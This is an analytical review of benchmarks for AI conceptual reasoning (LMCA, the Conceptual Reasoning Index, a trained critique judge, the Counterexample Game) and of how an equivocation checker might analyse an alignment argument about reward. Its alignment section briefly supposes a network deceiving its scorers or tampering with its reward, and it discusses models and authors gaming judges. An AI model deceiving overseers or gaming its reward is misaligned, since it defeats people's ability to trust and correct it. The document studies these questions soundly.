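The persuasion experiments mostly tested how ordinary readers respond to arguments, not how well the arguments are reasoned. A team now at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has rated by hand more than a thousand objections to arguments in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and similar fields. Models' ratings have moved closer to the team's, but in August 2026 the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling. The dataset has no labels for equivocation. It tests whether a model can recognise someone else's good objection, which is easier than finding a term that shifts in meaning unaided.

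### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset. It pairs each position, a text that defends some claim, with critiques that try to refute it. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the experts rate |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
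| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

The experts rate critiques because nobody can look up whether a conclusion such as utilitarianism is true. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it is hard to apply to infinite amounts of value. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the objection is sensible but would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases.

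Published sizes for the dataset differ because it has grown. The paper, dated September 2025 but released as a preprint in July 2026, lists 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

One of the researchers, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so more than half of the critiques have only one rater. So for most of the dataset, a model's score measures how closely it agrees with Cooper.

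The positions come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and other sources. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the first release. The researchers chose many of these because their best model judges gave them conflicting or high ratings, which makes the dataset harder for models. But they warn that a disproportionate share of the model-written critiques are weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A model could therefore get a fairly good score by recognising who wrote each critique.

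### A bad objection that a model praised

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection between 0 and 0.05 overall. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if Bertie had no such obligation. Another critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, is about the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

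Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection a score of 0.9 and wrote that the first premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

The objection is close to an equivocation, though the researchers don't call it one. "Contains an ought" can mean that the word "ought" appears in the premise, or that the premise claims somebody ought to do something. The objection is true in the first sense but damages the argument only in the second. Opus 4 described the premise as "grammatically descriptive" before it accepted the objection, much as Llama stated the ordinary meaning of "host" before it gave in.

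To measure how far a model's ratings are from an expert's, Cooper and colleagues use this formula, where Δ is the difference between the two ratings:

discrepancy = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't tell whether a poor objection is a weak attack on an important claim or a strong attack on an unimportant one. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted equally, because an expert who can't understand a critique can't rate much else about it.

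For the bad objection, the calculation is as follows.

| | Emery Cooper | Opus 4 | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Clarity, dead weight, single issue | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Discrepancy | | | 0.73 |

Opus 4's average discrepancy over the dataset was 0.242, so this was about three times as bad as usual.

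A second measure uses only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. For each pair, the model's penalty is the difference between the expert's two ratings if it reverses the expert's order, half that difference if it rates the critiques equally, and zero if it matches the expert's order. Guessing, which gets half of the comparisons wrong, had an average penalty of 0.173 per pair, and GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had 0.080. GPT-5 was therefore wrong about 23% of the time, when pairs are weighted by the difference between the expert's ratings. The figure was 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42% for GPT-4o, while GPT-4.1 nano did no better than guessing.

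Extended thinking made little difference. In ten pairs of otherwise similar models, the version with more thinking did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, and all the differences were small. But every model was prompted to reason step by step, so even the versions without extended thinking wrote out some reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, doesn't carry over to philosophy.

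The current LMCA score uses a third measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If mᵢ is the model's rating of critique i, eᵢ is the experts' average, and m̄ and ē are the means over all critiques, the score is

100 × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(eᵢ − ē) ÷ √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²]

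Correlation doesn't measure how generous a rater is. If the experts gave three critiques 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that gave them 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would score 100. The ranking measure also leaves this out, so Opus 4 would have lost nothing on the two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument if it had given the good one 0.95 and the bad one 0.9. A high score therefore shows that a model can sort objections from worst to best, which would help an author decide which to read first, but not that it can tell when none of them is worth reading.

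### How far the experts agree

Three other experts rated some of the critiques that Emery Cooper rated. The table compares how far their ratings and GPT-5's were, on average, from her first ratings of the same critiques.

| Expert | Critiques in common with Cooper | Expert's discrepancy | GPT-5's discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
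| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 28% to 50% more than the other experts' ratings did. That is a fairly small gap for a model from August 2025, and the team already thought top models were approaching expert performance.

In a stricter test, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The experts' final figures look somewhat better than they should, because each person's rating is part of the average and hours of discussion tend to bring people together. However, the team told raters not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

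The discussions give some support to rating critiques instead of conclusions. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still agreed closely on the critique's strength. But the raters are colleagues who share a rubric and an interest in AI risk, and Cooper et al. acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. According to the critique, it would be odd to say that somebody whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but that somebody born without legs isn't. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, which the team attributes to different intuitions about the example. The dispute is partly about what "freedom" means, so people could also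 easily disagree about whether an argument in a case like this equivocates.

Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. For example, the raters debated what the main conclusion of a blog post by Oesterheld was, even though he is on the team. If specialists can't always agree on a text's conclusion, they will sometimes disagree about whether that conclusion depends on a word keeping the same meaning.

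Under the rubric, when a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible interpretation on which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes one reading but not another, equally plausible one should get a very low score.

This rule suits equivocation well in one respect. A critic of the UFO argument has to show that it fails under both meanings of "UFO", so the arguer can't escape by switching between them. The rule also penalises false alarms, because a critique that alleges a shift of meaning fails if the text has an equally plausible reading without one.

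But the same rule can give a low score to a critique that correctly identifies an equivocation. Even if the author used "UFO" in two senses, a critique consisting only of "this equivocates" would score badly, because it fails on the equally plausible reading in which "UFO" has one sense and the argument relies on a bad hidden premise. A critique's low score is therefore not evidence that the position it criticizes is free of equivocation.

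### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI):

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly about cases in which an agent's choice is evidence of what others, such as copies of the agent, will do. It has 407 questions with right answers and another 130 about attitudes that don't count towards the index. Epoch AI notes that guessing would get 40% of the 407 right.

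Each part is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. From the experts' disagreements, the researchers estimate that even ideal ratings would score about 85 on LMCA, which puts the ceiling for the index at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

The figure of 85 gives a rough idea of how noisy the experts' ratings are. If each rating is the critique's true quality plus a random error, a correlation of 0.85 between true quality and the ratings would mean that true quality explains about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the ratings and error explains the other 28%.

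On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1 points). Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, so general capability doesn't fully determine the score. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate in about August 2027 and become less useful for telling the best models apart.

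The index is a poor guide to how well a model judges arguments, because models with very different abilities can get the same total. Given its total, Opus 5 would have an LMCA score of about 64 if it scored 95 on DTBench and 80 on ACCoRD, for example, but 71 if it scored 60 on ACCoRD with the same DTBench score. DTBench also adds little to comparisons between the best models, since Fable 5 already gets 98% of the questions right. The LMCA score alone, which Epoch AI charts separately, is a better guide to a model's judgement of arguments.

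Two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic, which also makes the highest-scoring model, though there is no sign that this affected the results. The standard isn't wholly independent of the models, because Emery Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges, and this could have moved some of her ratings towards theirs. On the 52 critiques in the stricter test, she felt that seeing the models' judgements helped little more than double-checking alone.

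Other researchers have started to use the benchmarks to look for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, for example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that training models to avoid risk left their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged.

### Consistency and shifts of meaning

ACCoRD, one part of the index, tests consistency between numbers or preferences. Equivocation is a different kind of inconsistency, in how an argument uses a word. In ACCoRD, for example, one copy of a model estimates the probability of A, and another copy estimates the probability of A and B together. The second estimate shouldn't be higher, because whenever A and B are both true, A is true.

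Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Models respond to every constraint with a probability or an order of preference, so they are never asked whether a term has changed its meaning.

A shift of meaning could still cause a violation. Suppose a model is asked how likely it is that a chess program has a goal. It takes "goal" to mean a conscious aim and answers 10%. Another copy is asked how likely it is that the program has a goal and will sacrifice a piece to achieve it. It takes "goal" to mean whatever the program's moves tend towards and answers 80%. These answers violate the constraint, but one can't tell from the numbers whether the copies interpreted the word differently or one of them made a mistake about probability. If the interpretations had been swapped, the first answer would have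 been high and the second low, and the test would not have detected the shift.

Consistency tests can even penalise a model for interpreting an ambiguous word correctly. For example, someone might argue that a program is free if its licence makes it free, that nobody pays for what is free, and therefore that nobody pays for such a program. A model might give each premise a probability of 95% by reading "free" in the sense that makes that premise true. If the argument were valid, the conclusion would have a probability of at least 90% (0.95 + 0.95 − 1). The model should give it a much lower probability, because people do pay for some programs with such licences. A constraint based on the argument's wording would mark that answer as inconsistent and reward a model that wrongly accepted the conclusion. The researchers' manual check may well have removed such constraints, but they are more likely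 to remain among the thousands that were checked only by an automated process.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to what is needed. A model first produces something that involves a concept, and a second prompt checks whether its evaluation agrees with its earlier use of that concept. The consistency rate is the share of pairs that agree. This test could show that a model uses one concept of "goal" when it writes and another when it evaluates, but not whether the model can find an equivocation in somebody else's essay.

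### Training a model to judge critiques

The experts' ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. They calculated its rating as the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if it gave a 60% probability to 2 and 40% to 7, its rating would be 4.

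Training on this average alone would let the model cheat by dividing its probability between 0 and 9 whenever the right answer was in the middle. The researchers instead trained it to match a bell curve q centred on the expert's rating, by minimising

−Σ q(d) log p(d)

over the ten digits d, where p(d) is the model's probability for each digit. A near miss then costs much less than a large error, which is sensible because the experts' own ratings are uncertain.

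The researchers split the dataset into training and test sets in five ways, and in all five the trained model was better than the original model at ranking unfamiliar critiques. It closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The training used only a few hundred rated critiques, which suggests that the original model already had much of the relevant ability but didn't use it.

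Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the researchers looked at the critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained model rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

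Before training, the model rated the average worthless critique as quite good, especially if a model had written it. It may have rated fluent, confident prose as sound reasoning, as people seem to do. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because other model judges helped choose the model-written critiques and tended to pick ones that such judges overrate.

To check whether the model had only learned to distrust a certain style, the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques, and it kept its advantage over the original model. Results were mixed on Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. Longer training, which the researchers evaluated on only one test set, improved results in both languages. In English, the average loss per pair fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 in the main experiment and 0.053 after twelve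 passes through the data.

Rewriting the critiques rules out the possibility that the model had memorised particular phrases, but the researchers acknowledge that it could still have used other shortcuts. A rewritten critique usually keeps its length, order of points and confident tone. The original model's ratings also hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, so whatever made it overrate bad ones survived the rewording. In a harder test, a model would rewrite strong human critiques in its own style, and people would rewrite weak model critiques in theirs.

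When a critique alleges equivocation, rewording the argument should sometimes change a judge's rating of the critique. Suppose somebody rewrites the argument about the program so that the first "free" becomes "unrestricted" and the second becomes "without charge". The equivocation disappears, and the gap in the reasoning becomes plain. A critique that says the argument uses "free" in two senses is now wrong, although it was right about the original version. Researchers could test a judge by rewording the argument this way, leaving the critique alone, and checking whether the judge's rating of the critique falls.

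The researchers hope that judges like this one could eventually help train other models to reason better. They also expect that those models would find ways to get high ratings without reasoning any better. The pessimists raise the same objection to training on human approval, and it applies at least as strongly to training on the ratings of a small model that imitates the approval of a few people.

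### The Counterexample Game

Many disputes about shifting terms depend on definitions, which philosophers test with counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do the same for 20 concepts, including friend, expert, to lie and to consent. The models started with a simple definition written by a philosopher, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated.

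Sixty of the counterexamples came from games in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles. Five people with philosophical training, including the two researchers, judged whether each one was valid, and so did Opus. The people accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. Each person judged all 60, which gives 300 comparisons with Opus. The counts below follow from the published results.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
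|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejects | 12 | 108 |

A person agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its approvals. Opus was therefore useful for filtering out bad counterexamples, but its approval was much weaker evidence that a counterexample was good. If other models behave similarly, an author who uses one model to check another's objections should trust its rejections more than its approvals.

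The people also often disagreed with each other. Pairs of them agreed on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Kappa between Opus and the majority human judgment was 0.42. Opus was more lenient than the people, but it agreed with them about which counterexamples were better about as much as they agreed with each other.

In one example, Opus accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game", and appealed to how psychologists and game theorists use the word. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game. Each side used a recognisable sense of "game", so a debate between them could easily turn into an argument about what the word means.

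Another disagreement was about ambiguity in the definition. The definition of "accuse" involved saying "someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, and one thought the mother was accusing the child. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean saying that someone did a thing that happens to be wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong. The mother's remark fits the first reading but not obviously the second, so whether the counterexample works may depend on the reading.

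Only one of five trained people mentioned this ambiguity, which suggests that experts often overlook double meanings when looking for something else. The rating form had options for two kinds of valid counterexample and two kinds of invalid one, but none for an ambiguous definition. Such an option would have shown how often Opus noticed ambiguous definitions.

Repeated revision made the definitions much longer but only slightly more accurate. In longer games between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. Accuracy, as rated by Opus, improved a little in the first two rounds and then stayed level. By Opus's lenient standard, 48% of the counterexamples were valid at the start and only 9% at the end, so most of the later revisions responded to invalid counterexamples. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help. Drucker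 and Mahowald didn't have people play under the same conditions, and people might have had similar trouble.

Some definitions also changed back and forth. In the games Opus played with itself, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, was added and removed about four times in ten rounds. Each revision may have looked reasonable by itself, but anyone who relied on the definition throughout would have used "expert" in different senses.

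Longer definitions make an essay harder to check. An annotator can test a use of "goal" by substituting a ten-word definition, but can hardly do the same with a 95-word list of conditions and exceptions. Until models improve, it would be wise to stop after two or three rounds and have a person choose the definition. Terms in AI safety may be harder for models to define than most of the 20 concepts, because models may have learned good definitions of words such as "lie" and "know" from the large philosophical literature on them.

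### Labels for equivocation

LMCA gives the model a position and a critique of it, so the model doesn't have to find a flaw itself. Cooper and colleagues also describe a way to use the dataset to test how well models find flaws. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't yet use them. This method wouldn't measure how well models find equivocations, because a model could get a high rating by finding some other flaw.

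The missing information is which of the 560 positions equivocate. Two or more specialists could read each position independently, before seeing any critiques, and record any equivocation, noting the two senses of the term and the step in the argument that fails. They would then mark every critique that alleges a shift of meaning and say whether the allegation is correct. With these labels, researchers could measure how well each model rates critiques that allege a shift, how many of the real shifts it finds without help, and how often it alleges one that isn't there.

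The existing positions probably contain too few equivocations to measure how often a model finds them. If 5% of the positions contained one, there would be only 28. A model that found 70% of those could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 53% to 87%. The other 532 positions would be plenty for measuring false alarms, since a false-alarm rate of 15% would have a margin of error of only about three points. To measure the detection rate to within ten points, researchers would need about 80 equivocations, so they would have to plant most of them, ideally keeping a sound version of each position they alter.

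The positions about AI safety need a separate score, because the published results combine them with ethics, politics and other subjects. A model might do well on familiar arguments about free will and badly on an argument about whether a trained network has goals. Some labellers should be people from outside the team who reject the conclusions its members tend to accept. If labellers found more equivocations in arguments whose conclusions they disliked, the labels would partly reflect belief bias, and a model that matched them would share that bias.

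If a position's author is available, the researchers should also ask what the author meant by each use of the disputed term and why they believed each premise. If Stoneham is right, some cases can't be settled any other way. The labellers should give their answers before hearing the author's explanation, so that the researchers can see how often specialists who have only the text reach the same verdict as those who have heard the explanation. A model that reads only the text could hardly be expected to do better than specialists who have only the text.

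## What an equivocation checker for alignment arguments would do, and where it could fail

An equivocation checker is a model that flags places where a term changes meaning in someone's argument. None of the tests described so far tries one out on alignment arguments in particular, so it helps to work through an example by hand. This is a compressed version of an argument that alignment researchers often discuss:

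- Training optimises a network for reward.
- Whatever optimises for something seeks means to it.
- So the network will seek means to reward.

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number the training algorithm uses as a measure of how well the network did. If the conclusion is true, a capable network might deceive the people who score its work, or tamper with the program that records the score. The argument as stated contains an equivocation, but a defender can repair it by adding a premise.

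### What "optimises" can mean

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training makes an image classifier accurate, but the classifier itself doesn't generally search for accurate answers.

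"The network optimises for reward" could therefore mean that training selected the network for getting reward, or that the network searches for ways to get it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses a third sense, in which an agent is a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without any internal search, whereas Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A checker with only one technical definition of "optimiser" would misread one of these texts.

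The argument also leaves out the step "so the network optimises for reward". This step connects the premise about training, in which the training does the optimising, to the conclusion, which is about what the network does. The table shows what happens to the argument under each reading of this step.

| What "optimises for reward" means | "The network optimises for reward" | "Whatever optimises for something seeks means to it" | Result |
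|---|---|---|---|
| Training selected the network for getting reward | True, given the premise about training | False: a bottle cap seeks nothing | Valid, with a false premise |
| The network searches for ways to get reward | Not shown | Plausible, if it searches through plans | Valid, with an unsupported premise |
| The network chooses reward over the task | Not shown | Plausible for a capable network | Valid, with an unsupported premise |
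| Training selected it, then it searches | True | Plausible, if it searches through plans | Conclusion does not follow |

The condition about plans matters because Hubinger and colleagues count the learning algorithm itself as an optimiser. It searches for settings of the network's parameters that score well, but it doesn't try to acquire more computers for the search, because its options are all lists of parameter values. A system will seek the means to an end only if its options include plans for getting those means.

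Turner calls it "locally invalid" to infer that selecting for reward produces an agent that optimises reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about people who decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an example of why the step fails. Suppose an agent gets reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. If the doors are later blue, the second agent will walk past them to reach some other red object. Neither agent needs to care about reward. As Turner argues, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever reliably goes with it.

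Turner objects that the argument from selection is too weak to establish its conclusion. This doesn't show that the conclusion is false, but he gives separate reasons for doubting that networks will mainly pursue reward.

The shift can be harder to notice when an agent keeps learning while it acts. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post that applies a similar distinction to Turner's claim, points out that an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions once people have deployed it, whereas an agent that keeps learning chooses actions and is reshaped at the same time. In an essay about the second kind of agent, both senses of "optimise" apply at the same time, and the surrounding sentences may not show which one the writer means.

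### A premise that repairs the argument

A defender could rewrite the argument like this:

- Training selects the network for getting reward on many tasks that have little else in common.
- Training of this kind usually produces a network that searches for plans that get reward.
- Whatever searches for plans to get something seeks means to it.
- So the network will probably seek means to reward.

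This version no longer equivocates, and it doesn't use the word "optimise". The argument now depends entirely on the added premise about what such training usually produces, a factual claim that people can look for evidence about.

Turner's essay contains some support for it. He grants that if an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforces its own skills only in its own context. He replies that this training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. He also says that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. This gap is important because a language model's training text already includes discussion of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

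The type of algorithm matters too. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a network directly according to the reward its actions earned. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A defender who means a particular algorithm should name it in the premise.

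Another possible source of support is *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from Redwood Research. Its principle is that we should expect AI systems to have motivations that cause behaviour which gets those motivations selected. Seeking reward fits this description, since a network that seeks reward will tend to score well. But the essay says that the motivations proposed by several rival hypotheses fit it too. The principle therefore supports the claim that training *might* produce a network that searches for reward, but the defender needs the claim that it *usually* does.

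A checker can succeed without settling any of this, by showing that the original argument needs such a premise and doesn't state one.

### The checker's steps

On this example, a checker would work as follows.

1. **Reconstruct the argument,** including steps the author left out. Here it adds "so the network optimises for reward" and marks the sentence as its own addition.
2. **List every use of each key term.** "Optimises" appears in both premises and in the added step. "Reward" and "means" also go on the list.
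3. **State the sense of each use,** with the words in the text that support that reading. The premise about training describes selection. The premise about means is plausible only if it describes search.
4. **Reread the whole argument under one sense at a time,** which produces the first three rows of the table above.
5. **Report whether the conclusion survives.** A useful report would be: "Under each single sense of 'optimises', one premise is false or unsupported. The argument needs a reason to think that training for reward produces a network that searches for reward."

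The author may reply that the premise is in another chapter, which the checker might not have seen.

Software already exists for the first step, which is to turn ordinary prose into numbered premises and a conclusion. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GAAR that does this. A language model first looks for fallacies, then writes out the argument with its unstated premises. It translates the result into first-order logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows and removes any premises the proof doesn't use. The model then translates the logic back into English. A model acting as judge decides whether the reconstruction is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the process starts again with the judge's comments.

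Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments averaging about 270 words. The average reconstruction had eight premises, about 41% of them unstated in the original. In their evaluation, all of GAAR's reconstructions were logically valid, compared with about 60% when they prompted the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly. GAAR had much less of an advantage in faithfulness to the original text. When a model judge compared its reconstructions with those of GPT-5.2, prompted directly at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 won 48.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

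A valid reconstruction can still equivocate, just as placeholders hid the shift in the argument that death is happiness. Let n be the network and r be reward. If the translation uses one symbol for "optimises", the argument is

Opt(n, r)
∀x ∀y [Opt(x, y) → Means(x, y)]
∴ Means(n, r)

and the solver will call it valid. With a separate symbol for each sense, it becomes

Selected(n, r)
∀x ∀y [Searches(x, y) → Means(x, y)]
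∴ Means(n, r)

which is invalid. Adding Selected(n, r) → Searches(n, r) makes it valid again, and this is the defender's extra premise in a stronger form, without the "usually". A checker that uses a solver should therefore decide on the senses *before* it translates anything, and give each sense its own symbol. The solver can then show exactly which link is missing.

### Charity that removes the shift

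An example from Ryu and colleagues shows how a reconstruction can hide a change of meaning. The original argument is that we allow contraception, that abortion is in effect no different, and that we should therefore allow abortion too. GAAR's first reconstruction used a single symbol for "we allow" and "we should allow", which turned a fact about what people do into a claim about what they ought to do. The solver passed the reconstruction, but the model judge rejected it, partly because the original conclusion was about what we *should* allow.

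The second attempt used two symbols and added the premise that if abortion and contraception are relevantly similar, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. The judge accepted this version as faithful, although GAAR's first stage had labelled the argument a false equivalence. Someone who read only the final version would see a valid argument with one doubtful premise, and might not realise that the author never stated or defended that premise.

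GAAR's judge has to follow the principle of charity and prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage, but a separate prompt, which Ryu and colleagues used to compare reconstructions, penalises any added premise that repairs a fallacy. Both instructions are reasonable, because a charitable reading helps a reader judge whether the conclusion can be defended, and a literal reading helps them judge whether the author has defended it. An equivocation checker should produce the literal version first, then the charitable one, and show the author what it added to produce the second.

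There is good evidence that looking for fallacies first makes reconstructions more faithful. Ryu and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no special handling of fallacies. On arguments with informal fallacies, the full system won 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties. There is little evidence for equivocation in particular, because it was not among the 25 types of fallacy the researchers planted in some of their arguments. The contraception example shows that a reconstruction can merge two senses, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

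### False alarms on technical terms

Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the "base optimiser" and a network that does its own searching a "mesa-optimiser". A checker might wrongly flag an essay that uses both terms for using "optimiser" in two senses. The algorithm and the network differ only in what they search through. Both search for options that score well on an objective, so "optimiser" has the same sense in both terms.

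"Objective" is a harder case. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which training uses to score the network, from the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its own search, and the behavioural objective, which the network's behaviour appears to pursue. An author who uses all three isn't equivocating if they keep the labels attached, but may be if they drop the labels halfway through and write only "the objective". A checker has to tell these cases apart, and it can't do so by counting the senses of "objective", because all three appear in both.

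The evidence that a checker would flag equivocation where there is none is indirect but fairly strong. Models raised many false alarms on SmartyPat-Bench and in Zhou and colleagues' comparisons of word senses, but nobody has published a false alarm rate for technical terms in alignment essays. Giving the checker the author's definitions would probably help, as would requiring it to name the conclusion that depends on each shift in meaning it reports.

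### A checker that shares the writer's confusion

Turner quotes several standard works on reinforcement learning that describe agents as maximising reward. He thinks this often reflects a mistaken belief, not just loose wording, and says he held that belief himself after writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory. Language models learn from text like this, so a model might treat "training optimises the network for reward" and "the network optimises for reward" as equivalent and not flag a switch between them.

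A checker could also flag arguments that don't equivocate. Turner's essay is well known among alignment researchers, and a model that has read many discussions of it might object to any claim that a network seeks reward, including the repaired version of the argument. On the original argument, it would look like an expert checker even though it was only repeating a familiar objection.

Both possibilities are conjecture, since no study has tested models on this argument. A simple way to look for them would be to keep the structure of the argument and change its subject:

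- The designer optimises a bottle cap for keeping water in.
- Whatever optimises for something seeks means to it.
- So the bottle cap will seek means to keep water in.

If a model rejects this argument but accepts the one about the network, its verdicts probably depend on the conclusions rather than the inference. If it rejects both the original network argument and its repaired version with the same objection, it has probably memorised the objection.

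Turner thinks the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that an agent would naturally want, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater", his name for what reward does during training. It then seems much less obvious why an agent would want to press the button that produces it. A checker could likewise replace each use of every key term with a neutral description of what it means there. The original premise is much easier to doubt when it is reworded as "If training has selected a system for something, the system seeks means to it."

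The checker's replacement for a word can be as loaded as the original. "Cognition-updater" reflects Turner's view of what reward does, and somebody who disagrees with him would choose a different phrase. The checker should show its replacements to the author, who can reject them.

### Revising until the flags stop

An author who sees a flag on "optimises" might change the premise about means to "whatever *pursues* something seeks means to it". A checker then has no repeated word to compare, but the argument still has the same gap, because the author has given no reason to think that a network pursues what training selected it for. The new version may even be more persuasive, since "pursues" sounds natural and the reader has no repeated term to suspect.

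An author can also get an equivocation past the checker by luck. Suppose the checker misses a particular equivocation 20% of the time, independently for each wording. An author who tries five wordings then has a 67% chance of at least one clean report (1 − 0.8⁵) without fixing the equivocation. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, but an author who learns what the checker overlooks could do better than chance.

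No study has measured this, so it is also conjecture. It resembles the problem with training models for human approval, except that here a person adapts to a model. Authors don't have to intend to cheat, because anyone who edits a sentence until a warning disappears will tend to keep whatever wording removed it.

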